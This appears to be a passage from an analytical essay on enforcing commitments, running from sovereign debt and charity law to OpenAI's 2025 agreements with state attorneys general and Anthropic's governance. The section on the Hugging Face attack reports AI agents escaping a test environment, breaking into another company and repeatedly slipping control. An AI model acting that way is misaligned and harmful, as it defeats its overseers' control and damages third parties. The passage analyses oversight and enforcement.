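The United States also made promises in the accords, but no comparable account secured them. It still paid some large debts. Before the revolution, Iran had paid into an American trust fund to buy military equipment, and $400 million of that money was left. In January 2016, after 35 years, the United States agreed to return it with about $1.3 billion in interest. In a statement quoted by the Jewish Press (2016), the United States gave the risk of losing the case as a reason. Hiyaw's *US Deposits 43 Million Compensation in Iran's Account* relays an Iranian state media report that the United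 States also paid $43 million under a tribunal award.

Iran had no way to force the United States to pay, although it could ask courts in other countries to enforce the tribunal's awards. The sums were also small for the United States. The $1.7 billion settlement was about 0.01 percent of annual US economic output, and paying it avoided the risk of a larger award.

Point I of the accords is closer to a promise of self-restraint, since the United States pledged "not to intervene, directly or indirectly, politically or militarily," in Iran's internal affairs. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Lawyers can argue about whether attacking a nuclear program counts as intervention in internal affairs, but Iran held no American deposit it could keep in response.

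### What the enforcers held

| Promisor | What an enforcer could keep or withhold | Could the promisor take it back? | Was the promisor stronger than all its enforcers together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Marshal, 1152 | His son | No | No |
| Trading cities | Future trade | No, but other merchants could replace it | Stronger than the merchants, but often not than their home states |
| English Crown after 1688 | Taxes and the throne | Only by winning a civil war | No |
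| Small debtor states | New loans, and sometimes customs revenue | Only by defeating the creditors' governments | No |
| American states, 1840s | New loans | No, but they could do without them | In practice, beyond the creditors' reach |
| Iran, 1981 | Cash in a Dutch bank | No | No |
| United States, on nonintervention in Iran | No deposit | Not applicable | Far stronger than Iran |

Iran's bond is the clearest case of one that the promisor could not take back. Its safety depended both on the wording of the agreement and on the money being held in the Netherlands, a close American ally that Iran could not coerce. If the United States were the promisor, it would be much harder to find a bank it could not pressure, because much of the world's banking uses dollars and American sanctions reach banks in many countries.

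Promisors sometimes kept promises even when their enforcers could not reach them. The American states repaid loans and the United States paid Iran, but these promises were about money and cost a limited amount to keep. In none of these cases did a ruler stronger than all its enforcers together give up an important power because they could punish it. William III accepted real limits on the Crown, but he needed Parliament's money for a war he might lose.

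## What surveys and past cases show about charity regulators

An American charity is usually much weaker than the state that supervises it. If its directors divert its money, a court can remove them and make them repay it, and they have no way to resist. Charity regulators therefore show how well an enforcer performs when it is stronger than the promisor but still has to find out about a breach and decide to act on it.

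### How the law locks charitable assets

A donor can commit assets to a public purpose through a trust deed or by giving them to a nonprofit corporation whose founding documents state that purpose. Nonprofit corporations may pay reasonable salaries, but they can't issue stock or pay dividends, and they must use their assets for their stated purpose. When California's attorney general questioned OpenAI about its restructuring plans, he cited the company's articles of incorporation, under which its assets are "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purpose (The Markup, 2025). This restriction has no end date and binds directors who join long after the gift.

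A company's shareholders can sue directors who misuse its money. A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries may be the public at large. Donors traditionally lack standing too, unless they reserved a right to sue when they made the gift. Some states have relaxed this rule. By Klick and Sitkoff's count in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), almost half the states allowed the donor of a charitable trust to enforce it.

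The attorney general sues on the public's behalf to enforce charities' obligations. Carlson and Calder (2018), in *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets*, trace this role to England, where courts began enforcing charitable trusts in the fifteenth century. The old law gave attorneys general no routine way to monitor charities, so American states began passing laws in 1943 requiring charities to register and report. An attorney general can now typically demand documents before deciding whether to sue, and can sue without showing that the breach harmed anyone in particular, both of which would be difficult for a private claimant.

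The directors still have a lot of freedom. According to Carlson and Calder, they don't have to be right, as long as they act with ordinary prudence and reasonably believe they are serving the organization's interests. The attorney general also has no right to run the charity from day to day. Suppose a nonprofit exists to develop AI safely, and its board approves the release of a model that many experts consider dangerous. To win in court, the attorney general would probably have to prove something worse than poor judgment, for instance that the directors ignored the nonprofit's purpose or had a personal stake in the release.

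If the attorney general does prove a breach, a court can choose among several remedies.

| Remedy | What the court does |
|---|---|
| Injunction | Forbids a transaction or practice, sometimes before a full trial |
| Repayment | Makes those responsible return diverted money to charitable use |
| Removal | Replaces directors or trustees |
| Dissolution | Closes the organization and passes its assets to another charity |
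| Redirection (*cy pres*) | Moves assets to a similar purpose when the original one has become impossible or impractical |

Repayment alone is a weak deterrent. A director who diverts $10 million and has a 40 percent chance of having to return it still expects to gain $6 million. In the enforcement condition, the loss L is then no larger than the gain B, so the director expects to profit from breaking the promise whenever p, the chance of repayment, is below 1. Fines, bans on running charities and criminal charges can make L large enough to deter. An injunction can prevent the gain, but only if the attorney general hears about the plan in time.

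In 2015 the Federal Trade Commission and agencies from all 50 states sued four sham cancer charities, accusing them of taking more than $187 million from donors (Atkins, Goldman and colleagues, *Charitable Oversight*, 2025). The charities closed, but they had already spent most of the money.

### The Hershey sale

Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, put most of his fortune into a trust that runs a boarding school for needy children. In 2002 the trust controlled 77 percent of the votes in the Hershey company, whose shares made up more than half of the trust's assets. To diversify its holdings, the trustees put the company up for sale. The chewing gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion, according to Fortune (2016).

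On August 12, Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to make any sale subject to its approval. He argued that a buyer would probably cut jobs and close plants around the town of Hershey. On September 4 a judge barred the trustees from making even an "understanding" that could commit them to a sale. An appeals court upheld the order two weeks later, and the trustees gave up on selling that week.

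The first judge reasoned that property given to charity is partly public property, so the attorney general could ask whether a sale would harm the public even if the trust deed allowed it. The appeals court, in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (Colins, 2002), held only that the judge had apparently reasonable grounds for pausing an irreversible sale, and did not decide whether that reasoning was correct. Judge Pellegrini, dissenting, replied that an attorney general may enforce a trust's terms for its beneficiaries but has no authority to act as a co-trustee. This is a strong objection, because the trust existed for the schoolchildren rather than for the company's workers. The first judge wondered whether Hershey had meant the trust to keep control of his company, but the trustees dropped the sale before any court settled the question.

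The company's shares had risen from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the planned sale and fell to $65.00 when the trustees abandoned it. After adjusting for market movements, Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust, the charity that the attorney general was supposed to protect. The estimate concerns one company and depends on what investors expected at the time, so it may be quite inaccurate. Even so, it is hard to see how the children gained from the intervention.

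Fisher stopped a multibillion-dollar deal in about five weeks, which is strong evidence of an attorney general's power but weaker evidence that this power serves a charity's purpose. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and those officials may put more effort into popular causes than good ones. Neglect is probably a more common problem because, as Klick and Sitkoff note, supervising charities usually offers little political reward.

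An attorney general can also release a charity's managers from their commitments. According to Quimbee's summary of a later lawsuit, *In re Milton Hershey School Trust*, the school's alumni had complained that the managers were straying from the trust's purpose. The attorney general investigated and negotiated a reform agreement, but later agreed with the managers to change it. The alumni sued to undo the changes, and the trial court dismissed their case. In 2006 Pennsylvania's supreme court confirmed that they lacked standing. Escrow has the same weakness when the two parties can jointly release the bond.

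### Keeping the assets or their value

Charitable restrictions helped keep the Detroit Institute of Arts' collection from being sold after the city went bankrupt in 2013 with about $18 billion of debt. Creditors wanted the city to sell the art, which was worth around $4.6 billion, but Michigan's attorney general issued an opinion that it was held in a charitable trust. The bankruptcy judge thought this view would almost certainly prevail in court and approved a plan that preserved the collection.

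Atkins and colleagues credit the attorney general with saving the art "by simply taking a position." The opinion must have helped, but the plan also succeeded because foundations, the state and the museum pledged about $816 million to support the city's pensions. That money gave retirees a reason to accept the plan.

When a charity sells its business to a for-profit company, the restriction to charitable use applies to the sale proceeds instead. The National Association of Attorneys General calls such a sale a health care conversion when the charity is a hospital or similar organization. The attorney general checks that the directors have met their duties and that the proceeds stay in charitable use, often as the endowment of a new foundation. In 2003, for example, the hospital chain HCA bought Health Midwest, a nonprofit system in Kansas City, for about $1.1 billion. After the attorneys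 general of Missouri and Kansas intervened, the net proceeds went to endow two health foundations.

Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, tried to avoid such a payment. In 1993 it moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the shares to investors. It argued that it had not converted, and so owed nothing to charity, because the nonprofit still existed and controlled the subsidiary. Consumer groups and legislators objected. The main regulator, California's Department of Corporations, which supervised health plans, eventually insisted on a charitable payment. When the conversion was completed in 1996, two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, received more than $3 billion in cash and WellPoint shares.

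The hardest part of a conversion is often setting the price. If directors sell a business worth $3 billion for $1 billion, perhaps because they hope to work for the buyer, the public loses $2 billion even if the full $1 billion goes to charity. Paying the foundation partly in shares reduces this risk, because the foundation then gains if the business turns out to be worth more than the sale price.

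A nonprofit that sells its assets at a fair price recovers their value, but the sale doesn't bind the buyer to the nonprofit's promises about how they will be used. That may be acceptable for a health insurer, since a foundation can use the money to pay for clinics. But if an AI nonprofit had promised to withhold a dangerous model and then sold it, the new owner could release it. To preserve that restraint, a regulator would have to block the sale or make the buyer accept the same limits.

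### How many people do this work

Researchers at the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School collected data on state charity offices in 2013 and 2014 for what they describe as the first systematic study of the subject, *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016). They compared the laws of 56 states, territories and the District of Columbia. They also surveyed 61 offices, of which 92 percent replied, and interviewed officials in 39 of them.

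Researchers counted about 355 lawyers and other staff working on charities in 48 jurisdictions. Nearly a third of these jurisdictions had the equivalent of less than one full-time employee doing this work.

| Staff, in full-time posts | Share of jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 31% |
| 1 to 2.9 | 21% |
| 3 to 4.9 | 15% |
| 5 to 9.9 | 15% |
| 10 or more | 19% |

The 355 staff had about a million charities to oversee, or roughly 2,800 each. Nobody seems to have repeated the count. The Urban Institute's *Regulation of Nonprofits and Philanthropy Project* lists the group's work up to 2026 and includes no newer staffing survey. In 2025 Atkins and colleagues, ten state and federal officials, wrote that states' resources for this work had largely stayed the same while the number of charities grew. *Toward the Ideal of Uniformity, Transparency and Efficiency in State Regulation* (Gano and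 Emerson, 2025) puts the number of charities at about 1.4 million. If there were still 355 staff, each would have almost 4,000.

These averages understate what a state could do in a major case. Most charities are small and need little attention, and an attorney general can borrow lawyers from other divisions, such as consumer protection and antitrust. Small staffs are a bigger problem for routine monitoring, which is how a regulator might discover a major case.

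Lott and colleagues found no statistical relationship between an office's size and its use of most kinds of enforcement, although larger offices were more likely to seek criminal penalties and repayment. Staffing may still matter, because the survey recorded which actions an office takes but not how often. An office that wins one injunction is therefore counted the same as one that wins fifty. In a 2018 brief on the same data, the Urban Institute reported that offices with more staff had a wider range of activities.

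### Tips and settlements

Gano and Emerson, both retired regulators, write that states spend most of their charity oversight resources on processing registrations. Investigations generally begin with a complaint, a legally required notice or a news story. Carlson and Calder also list whistleblowers and former employees as sources. Donors are often poor informants because they can't see how a charity spent their money.

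New York officials found violations without waiting for tips by searching tax filings for charities that had reported loans to their own officers or directors, which state law forbids. They wrote to the charities and brought almost all of them into compliance without suing. This worked because the charities had disclosed the loans on a standard form. AI developers file no comparable form that would show whether they had trained a model they promised not to train.

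Advance notice can alert a regulator while it can still stop a transaction, but many states don't require it. Of 44 attorney general offices, 43 percent were entitled to notice of a charity's merger and about a third to notice of major asset sales. Only 14 percent were entitled to notice when a charity amended its articles of incorporation, which it might do to weaken its stated purpose.

When regulators find a problem, they usually try to resolve it quietly. In the survey, 88 percent of offices said they obtained settlements and 85 percent informal resolutions, while 79 percent sought injunctions and 53 percent had obtained or would seek a court order to dissolve a charity. Regulators prefer quiet resolutions partly because of cost and partly because publicity may drive away donors and hurt the charity they want to protect.

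A private settlement does little to deter other charities, which may never hear of it, and it spares the offender's reputation. But a settlement can be stronger than a court victory if it requires regular reports and outside monitoring, because the regulator then no longer depends on tips. Atkins and colleagues note that states often file settlements with a court, which then keeps the authority to enforce them. The terms will depend partly on what each side expects from a trial, and a company with billions of dollars can afford a longer trial than most charity regulators can.

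### Who can enforce a public benefit corporation's purpose

A company can adopt a public purpose without becoming a charity. The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. The corporation still owns its assets and can pay its profits to investors.

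Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, only stockholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares can sue over this balance. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. For a company worth $500 billion, the threshold is $10 billion before it lists and $2 million afterward. Customers, members of the public, and employees who own no shares can't sue to enforce the balance. The attorney general has no special role in enforcing it either, but can take the drastic step of asking a court to revoke any corporation's charter for abusing its powers.

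Stockholders who qualify to sue may have little reason to do so. If releasing a model early would raise the share price, suing to stop it would go against their own financial interest. They would also probably lose, because the law treats directors as having met their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve it. Since 2020, a simple majority of the voting shares has usually been enough to give up public benefit status, whereas a charity's directors cannot vote to release its assets from their purpose.

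A nonprofit that owns enough of the company to sue could be more willing to do so than other investors, and the attorney general could press its directors to act. Without such an arrangement, turning a charity's business into a public benefit corporation shifts enforcement of its purpose from a public official to investors. In 2025, signatories of an open letter reported by Fortune warned that OpenAI's proposed restructuring would strip the attorneys general of California and Delaware of their oversight power. The two officials later kept some of that power through agreements with the company.

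## The OpenAI case, from the 2025 agreements to the 2026 lawsuits

Those agreements settled a dispute about how much of OpenAI the two officials could still supervise. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 its board created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit fully controlled the subsidiary, investors' profits were capped, and the mission took precedence over profit. The attorney general of either Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, or California, where it operates, could sue the nonprofit's directors for neglecting the mission.

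### How the plan changed

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the whole business. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and pursue charitable projects in health care, education and science. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review that October, and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice, in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two officials.

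It was unclear what "control" would mean. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers, warned the attorneys general that they had authority only over the decisions of the nonprofit's board. If the company's directors put profit ahead of safety, the nonprofit might be able to dismiss them, but their replacements would have the same legal duty to balance the mission against shareholders' interests and might make the same choice.

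The two officials had a strong bargaining position because they could try to block the restructuring in court. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that its recent investors had made their funding conditional on a change of structure. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, published in the journalist's newsletter Obsolete, indicates that OpenAI might have had to pay back $26.6 billion if the change had fallen through. OpenAI therefore had a strong financial reason to seek the officials' consent, which it could get only by accepting their terms.

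OpenAI had some leverage too. Obsolete cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California, although chief executive Sam Altman said he had told Bonta the company would not threaten to do so. After the deal, the California Attorney General's Office listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state among the concessions it had won (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). That commitment protects California's jobs and tax revenue more obviously than it protects humanity from dangerous AI, but it also keeps the company's offices and staff within easy reach of California's courts.

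### The California memorandum

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding on October 27, 2025, and OpenAI completed the restructuring, which it called a recapitalization, the next day. The nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company, a stake then worth $130 billion. It also received a special class of shares, Class N, that carries the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The California Attorney General's Office (2025) published the memorandum, which has 28 clauses. These matter most for enforcement:

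| Clause | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 2 | The nonprofit controls the company while it holds the Class N shares, and its board decides whether to give them up |
| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests |
| 11 | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it |
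| 18 | Members of the nonprofit's board are available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff quarterly |
| 19 | The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of California |
| 24 | The San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes |
| 27 | The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing |

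Clause 8 is stricter than the ordinary rule for a public benefit corporation, but a breach would be hard to prove. OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, states that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to be effective. A director who voted to release a risky model could therefore argue that staying ahead of competitors serves the mission. The attorney general would then have to show that the director was really thinking about money.

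Clause 11 allows the safety committee to act but does not require it to. The clause mentions halting the release of a model, but not its training or testing. Clause 9, however, gives the committee oversight of model development and a right to approve actions that affect safety. The details are in a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee could stop a dangerous experiment.

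The provisions give Bonta's office better access to information than most charity regulators get. Under clause 20, the office can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review a proposed change, and the 21 days don't start until OpenAI has supplied all the material facts. But the office can't veto a change. If it objects, it has to persuade a judge, and 21 days is not long. In the Hershey case, 23 days passed between the attorney general's request and the first order blocking the sale.

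Clause 27 prevents OpenAI from rewriting its promises on its own, the way Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment. But a future attorney general could still agree to weaken them, which is the kind of agreement the Hershey school's alumni complained about, and the public would have no say.

The memorandum sets no penalty for breaking any of these promises. OpenAI has not deposited any money and owes no fixed sum if it breaks one. Suppose it released a model against the safety committee's orders and earned $1 billion before a judge made it withdraw the model. The memorandum would not require OpenAI to give up the $1 billion, so the attorney general would have to rely on some other law to take it away. OpenAI would face punishment for contempt of court only if it then disobeyed the judge.

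Clause 2 creates a different difficulty, because the memorandum doesn't forbid the nonprofit's board to surrender control. If the board gave up the Class N shares, many of the other protections would end with them, including its right under clause 7 to veto changes to the company's mission. The attorney general would probably receive 21 days' notice, since this would be a change of control. He could also sue the directors under ordinary charity law for giving away something valuable without good reason.

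Delaware's terms are nearly the same as California's. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (Not For Private Gain, 2025) counts 20 requirements and matches Delaware's paragraphs to California's clauses. Delaware put its terms in a statement of no objection, whereas California signed an agreement with OpenAI. Delaware's announcement doesn't include a promise about where OpenAI will have its headquarters. Jennings's office hired the investment bank Moelis to help judge whether the nonprofit was getting a fair price. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. Having two enforcers is useful because a California official who loses interest or agrees to weaker terms can't release OpenAI from what it promised Delaware.

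### Objections to the deal

Not For Private Gain concluded that the restructuring went against OpenAI's charitable mission but was much better than the original plan. It said the regular meetings might even lead to more supervision than before, when the attorneys general had broader powers but no routine for using them.

Its main concern was that the nonprofit and the company had almost the same directors. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board. The nonprofit's power to dismiss the company's directors has little effect if its board members would have to use it against themselves.

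Other shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. They could use this power against a director who seemed too cautious. When the nonprofit held 26 percent, removing a director without its votes would have required about 90 percent of the other shares. The nonprofit's stake has since fallen to 22.5 percent, so the requirement is now 86 percent.

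The nonprofit also has a financial interest in the company's growth. Besides its current shares, it holds a warrant that will give it more if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain points out that this could bias the safety committee toward releasing models quickly. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, which would lose money if a long delay let competitors overtake the company.

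Obsolete regards the end of the profit caps as the greater loss. The economist Luigi Zingales, a critic it quotes, puts the cap at 100 times the money invested. At that level, an investor who had put in $1 billion could have received at most $100 billion, and anything beyond that would have gone to the nonprofit. Such a cap makes no difference in ordinary times, but if OpenAI came close to decisive AI capability, it would limit what investors could gain by pushing the company to ignore its promises. In the enforcement condition, the cap limited B without anyone having to detect a breach.

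A year after the deal, a group of critics graded OpenAI's behavior in an *OpenAI Report Card*. By then the nonprofit had 11 directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. The agreements had given OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who served only the nonprofit. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. The report card criticizes OpenAI for doing the bare minimum. But OpenAI did keep its promise, and anyone could check this because the promise specified a number of directors and a date.

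The report card also lists possible conflicts of interest. For example, about two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and another director own shares. The report card adds that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in roughly two years, one of them shortly before its agents attacked another company. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but not all of them concern breaches. The report card states that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff its safety committee properly, but none of the 28 clauses does. Clause 13 merely lets the nonprofit obtain staff and other resources from the company for free if it reasonably needs them.

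### The case for the deal

OpenAI argued that a charity could not pay for the work. Its GPT-3 model, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as its first model had two years earlier. In 2025 Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI and Google $75 billion. OpenAI told Bonta that if it could not raise comparable sums, AGI might end up with companies that had no charitable mission. Those companies would also be outside the attorneys general's authority over charities. The Office of Senator Chris Coons made a similar case in *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), welcoming a deal that left a nonprofit in control and gave the company the flexibility to compete.

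Zingales doubted that capping returns at 100 times the money invested would deter many investors. OpenAI had already reported that many potential investors had declined because they wanted ordinary shares. Both claims are hard to test. Investors' conditions for funding OpenAI are evidence of what they wanted, but OpenAI had agreed to those conditions, and they later helped it argue that it had no choice.

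OpenAI also denied that any charitable assets had been diverted. The nonprofit had transferred assets to the subsidiary in 2019 at a price based on an independent valuation, and still owned its stake. Critics had compared the plan to the conversions of nonprofit health insurers in the 1990s. OpenAI answered that its nonprofit was not converting and would keep control. Blue Cross of California had made much the same argument about WellPoint, without success. But OpenAI was right that some of the earlier cases rested on statutes written specifically for health care.

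It's hard to say whether the attorneys general should have held out for more. Winning a lawsuit would have preserved the old structure, with profit caps and a nonprofit in full control, but losing might have left them with the December 2024 plan and almost no authority over the company.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, tried to enforce its nonprofit mission in court. He sued in federal court in August 2024, when he also owned a competitor, xAI. California's attorney general can authorize a private person, called a relator, to sue over a charity on the public's behalf. Musk applied for this status, but Attorney General Bonta's office refused him in April 2025, according to a *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) that OpenAI filed with the court. Musk had to proceed as a donor, arguing that his gifts had created a charitable trust.

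At the trial, which began in April 2026, Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaching that trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft, a major investor, of helping them. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from the board, undo the for-profit structure and award damages to OpenAI's charitable arm. His expert witness attributed $134 billion of the company's value to Musk's donations.

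OpenAI denied promising to remain a nonprofit forever. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, OpenAI's lawyers also argued that Musk's donations were not specific enough to create a charitable trust. They portrayed him as a competitor who had wanted to run OpenAI and sued only after it succeeded without him.

On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of evidence and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors decided the case on timing, finding that Musk had sued too late. A claim for breach of charitable trust had to be filed within three years, so his suit was late if he knew, or should have known, about the breach before August 2021. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he was unaware of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had ended in 2017 and that it had set up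 its for-profit arm in 2019.

That was the first question on the verdict form, so the jurors never considered the others (Daily Journal, 2026, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding as the court's own the same day and dismissed the claims. She said that substantial evidence supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

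So neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had broken it. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, insisted that the finding was substantive because Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. Time limits exist partly to prevent that, but a donor's delay is not evidence of whether a charity lost what belonged to it.

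Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that the appeal will depend on a narrow legal question, such as when a reasonable person should have realized that OpenAI had changed. Even if Musk won the appeal, the most likely result would be another trial.

Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when a promisor changes gradually. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019, took billions of dollars from Microsoft in 2023 and removed the profit caps in 2025. An enforcer who sues at the first step may seem to be overreacting, since the nonprofit is still in charge, but by the time the change is unmistakable, it may be too late to challenge that step.

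The court's finding does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties to the case. They agreed not to object to the recapitalization, but that agreement depends on OpenAI having given them accurate information. Clause 23 of the memorandum also preserves California's rights in other litigation.

### The Hugging Face attack and California's suit

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped an isolated testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21. California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16, he sued both OpenAI and its nonprofit.

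The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping in the preceding weeks. OpenAI itself says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

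Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His first point has some force, because the Federal Trade Commission had demanded safety documents from Anthropic as well as OpenAI in October. But a problem that every lab shares is a reason to investigate all of them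 rather than excuse one. The court has not yet ruled on the document dispute.

The complaint's first page cites only two laws, California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute. The opening paragraphs, which set out the main allegations, mention neither charity law nor the 2025 memorandum. This is a little surprising, because in September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board that OpenAI's charitable mission required safe AI and that they would enforce this. Clause 18 of the memorandum also requires OpenAI to work with Bonta's office to give it timely information about its operations, which is close to what he now accuses OpenAI of refusing to do.

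Bonta has probably chosen an easier case than one under charity law, where he would have to prove more than poor judgment by the nonprofit's directors. The memorandum also sets no penalty. A nuisance claim concerns the danger to the public, regardless of what the directors were thinking, and it applies to testing as well as to released products. The claim that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards makes its public statements something like enforceable promises. A company can reduce the risk of such a claim by being more careful, but also by promising less.

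### How likely a penalty is, and how large

The attack shows how low p can be even with a cooperative arrangement in place. The memorandum entitled Bonta's office to quarterly meetings with senior staff, but OpenAI's staff could not have told him about an attack they had not noticed. Hugging Face noticed because it was the victim. If OpenAI had instead skipped a safety test and nothing had gone wrong, no outsider would have had reason to complain. The agreements are most useful for actions that OpenAI knows about and would have to take openly, such as changing its mission or board.

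Four months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the lawsuit, and Bonta was still asking for basic facts. A company that releases new models every few months could have replaced the systems in question before a judge heard the evidence.

The loss, L, is also uncertain. California's unfair competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty losses of control would cost at most $200,000, which OpenAI earns in about two minutes. If the court instead counted each of a million misled customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he is challenging, but the profits from a poorly guarded experiment may be hard to calculate.

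Investors' reactions could cost OpenAI more than the court does. The company was worth $852 billion at the time of the Musk verdict, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and was preparing to go public. If the suit reduced that value by 1 percent, its owners would lose about $8.5 billion. But they might lose nothing if investors thought looser testing helped OpenAI build better models.

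The attorneys general had their best chance to impose a large loss on OpenAI before October 2025, while it still needed their consent to keep billions of dollars of investment. They gave that consent in exchange for promises, and could not easily withdraw it once the recapitalization was complete. They could have tried something similar to escrow, where an agent would have kept part of the bond until OpenAI had performed, for example by making the nonprofit's directors agree in advance to a fixed penalty for each breach.

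An injunction may now be the most useful thing Bonta can win. A judge could order specific safeguards for testing, and OpenAI would be in contempt if it ignored them. Someone would still have to check compliance, and would need to understand OpenAI's experiments well enough to know when an agent had escaped.

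## Trustees and public promises at AI companies

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could bargain with OpenAI because it began as a charity. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general supervises its mission. Its founders made it a public benefit corporation and later gave a group of trustees the power to choose most of its directors. Like nearly every large AI developer, Anthropic has also made public promises about safety, backed by little except its reputation. A company accepts both constraints voluntarily. If it breaks its word, it could lose control of its board to the trustees, or lose the trust of its customers, staff and investors.

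### How the trust chooses Anthropic's board

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. They hold a special Class T stock that lets them elect and remove directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees could at first choose only one of the five directors but would eventually choose three.

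The board now has seven seats, and the trust elects four of them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
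| T (one share) | The trust | The election and removal of most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The founders' share decides ordinary shareholder votes, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if the founders can't reach a majority on how to use the share, it votes in the same proportions as Class A. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days.

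*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. To stop the release of a dangerous model, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the directors would then have to overrule the managers. The trustees do get advance notice of some actions. One is the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

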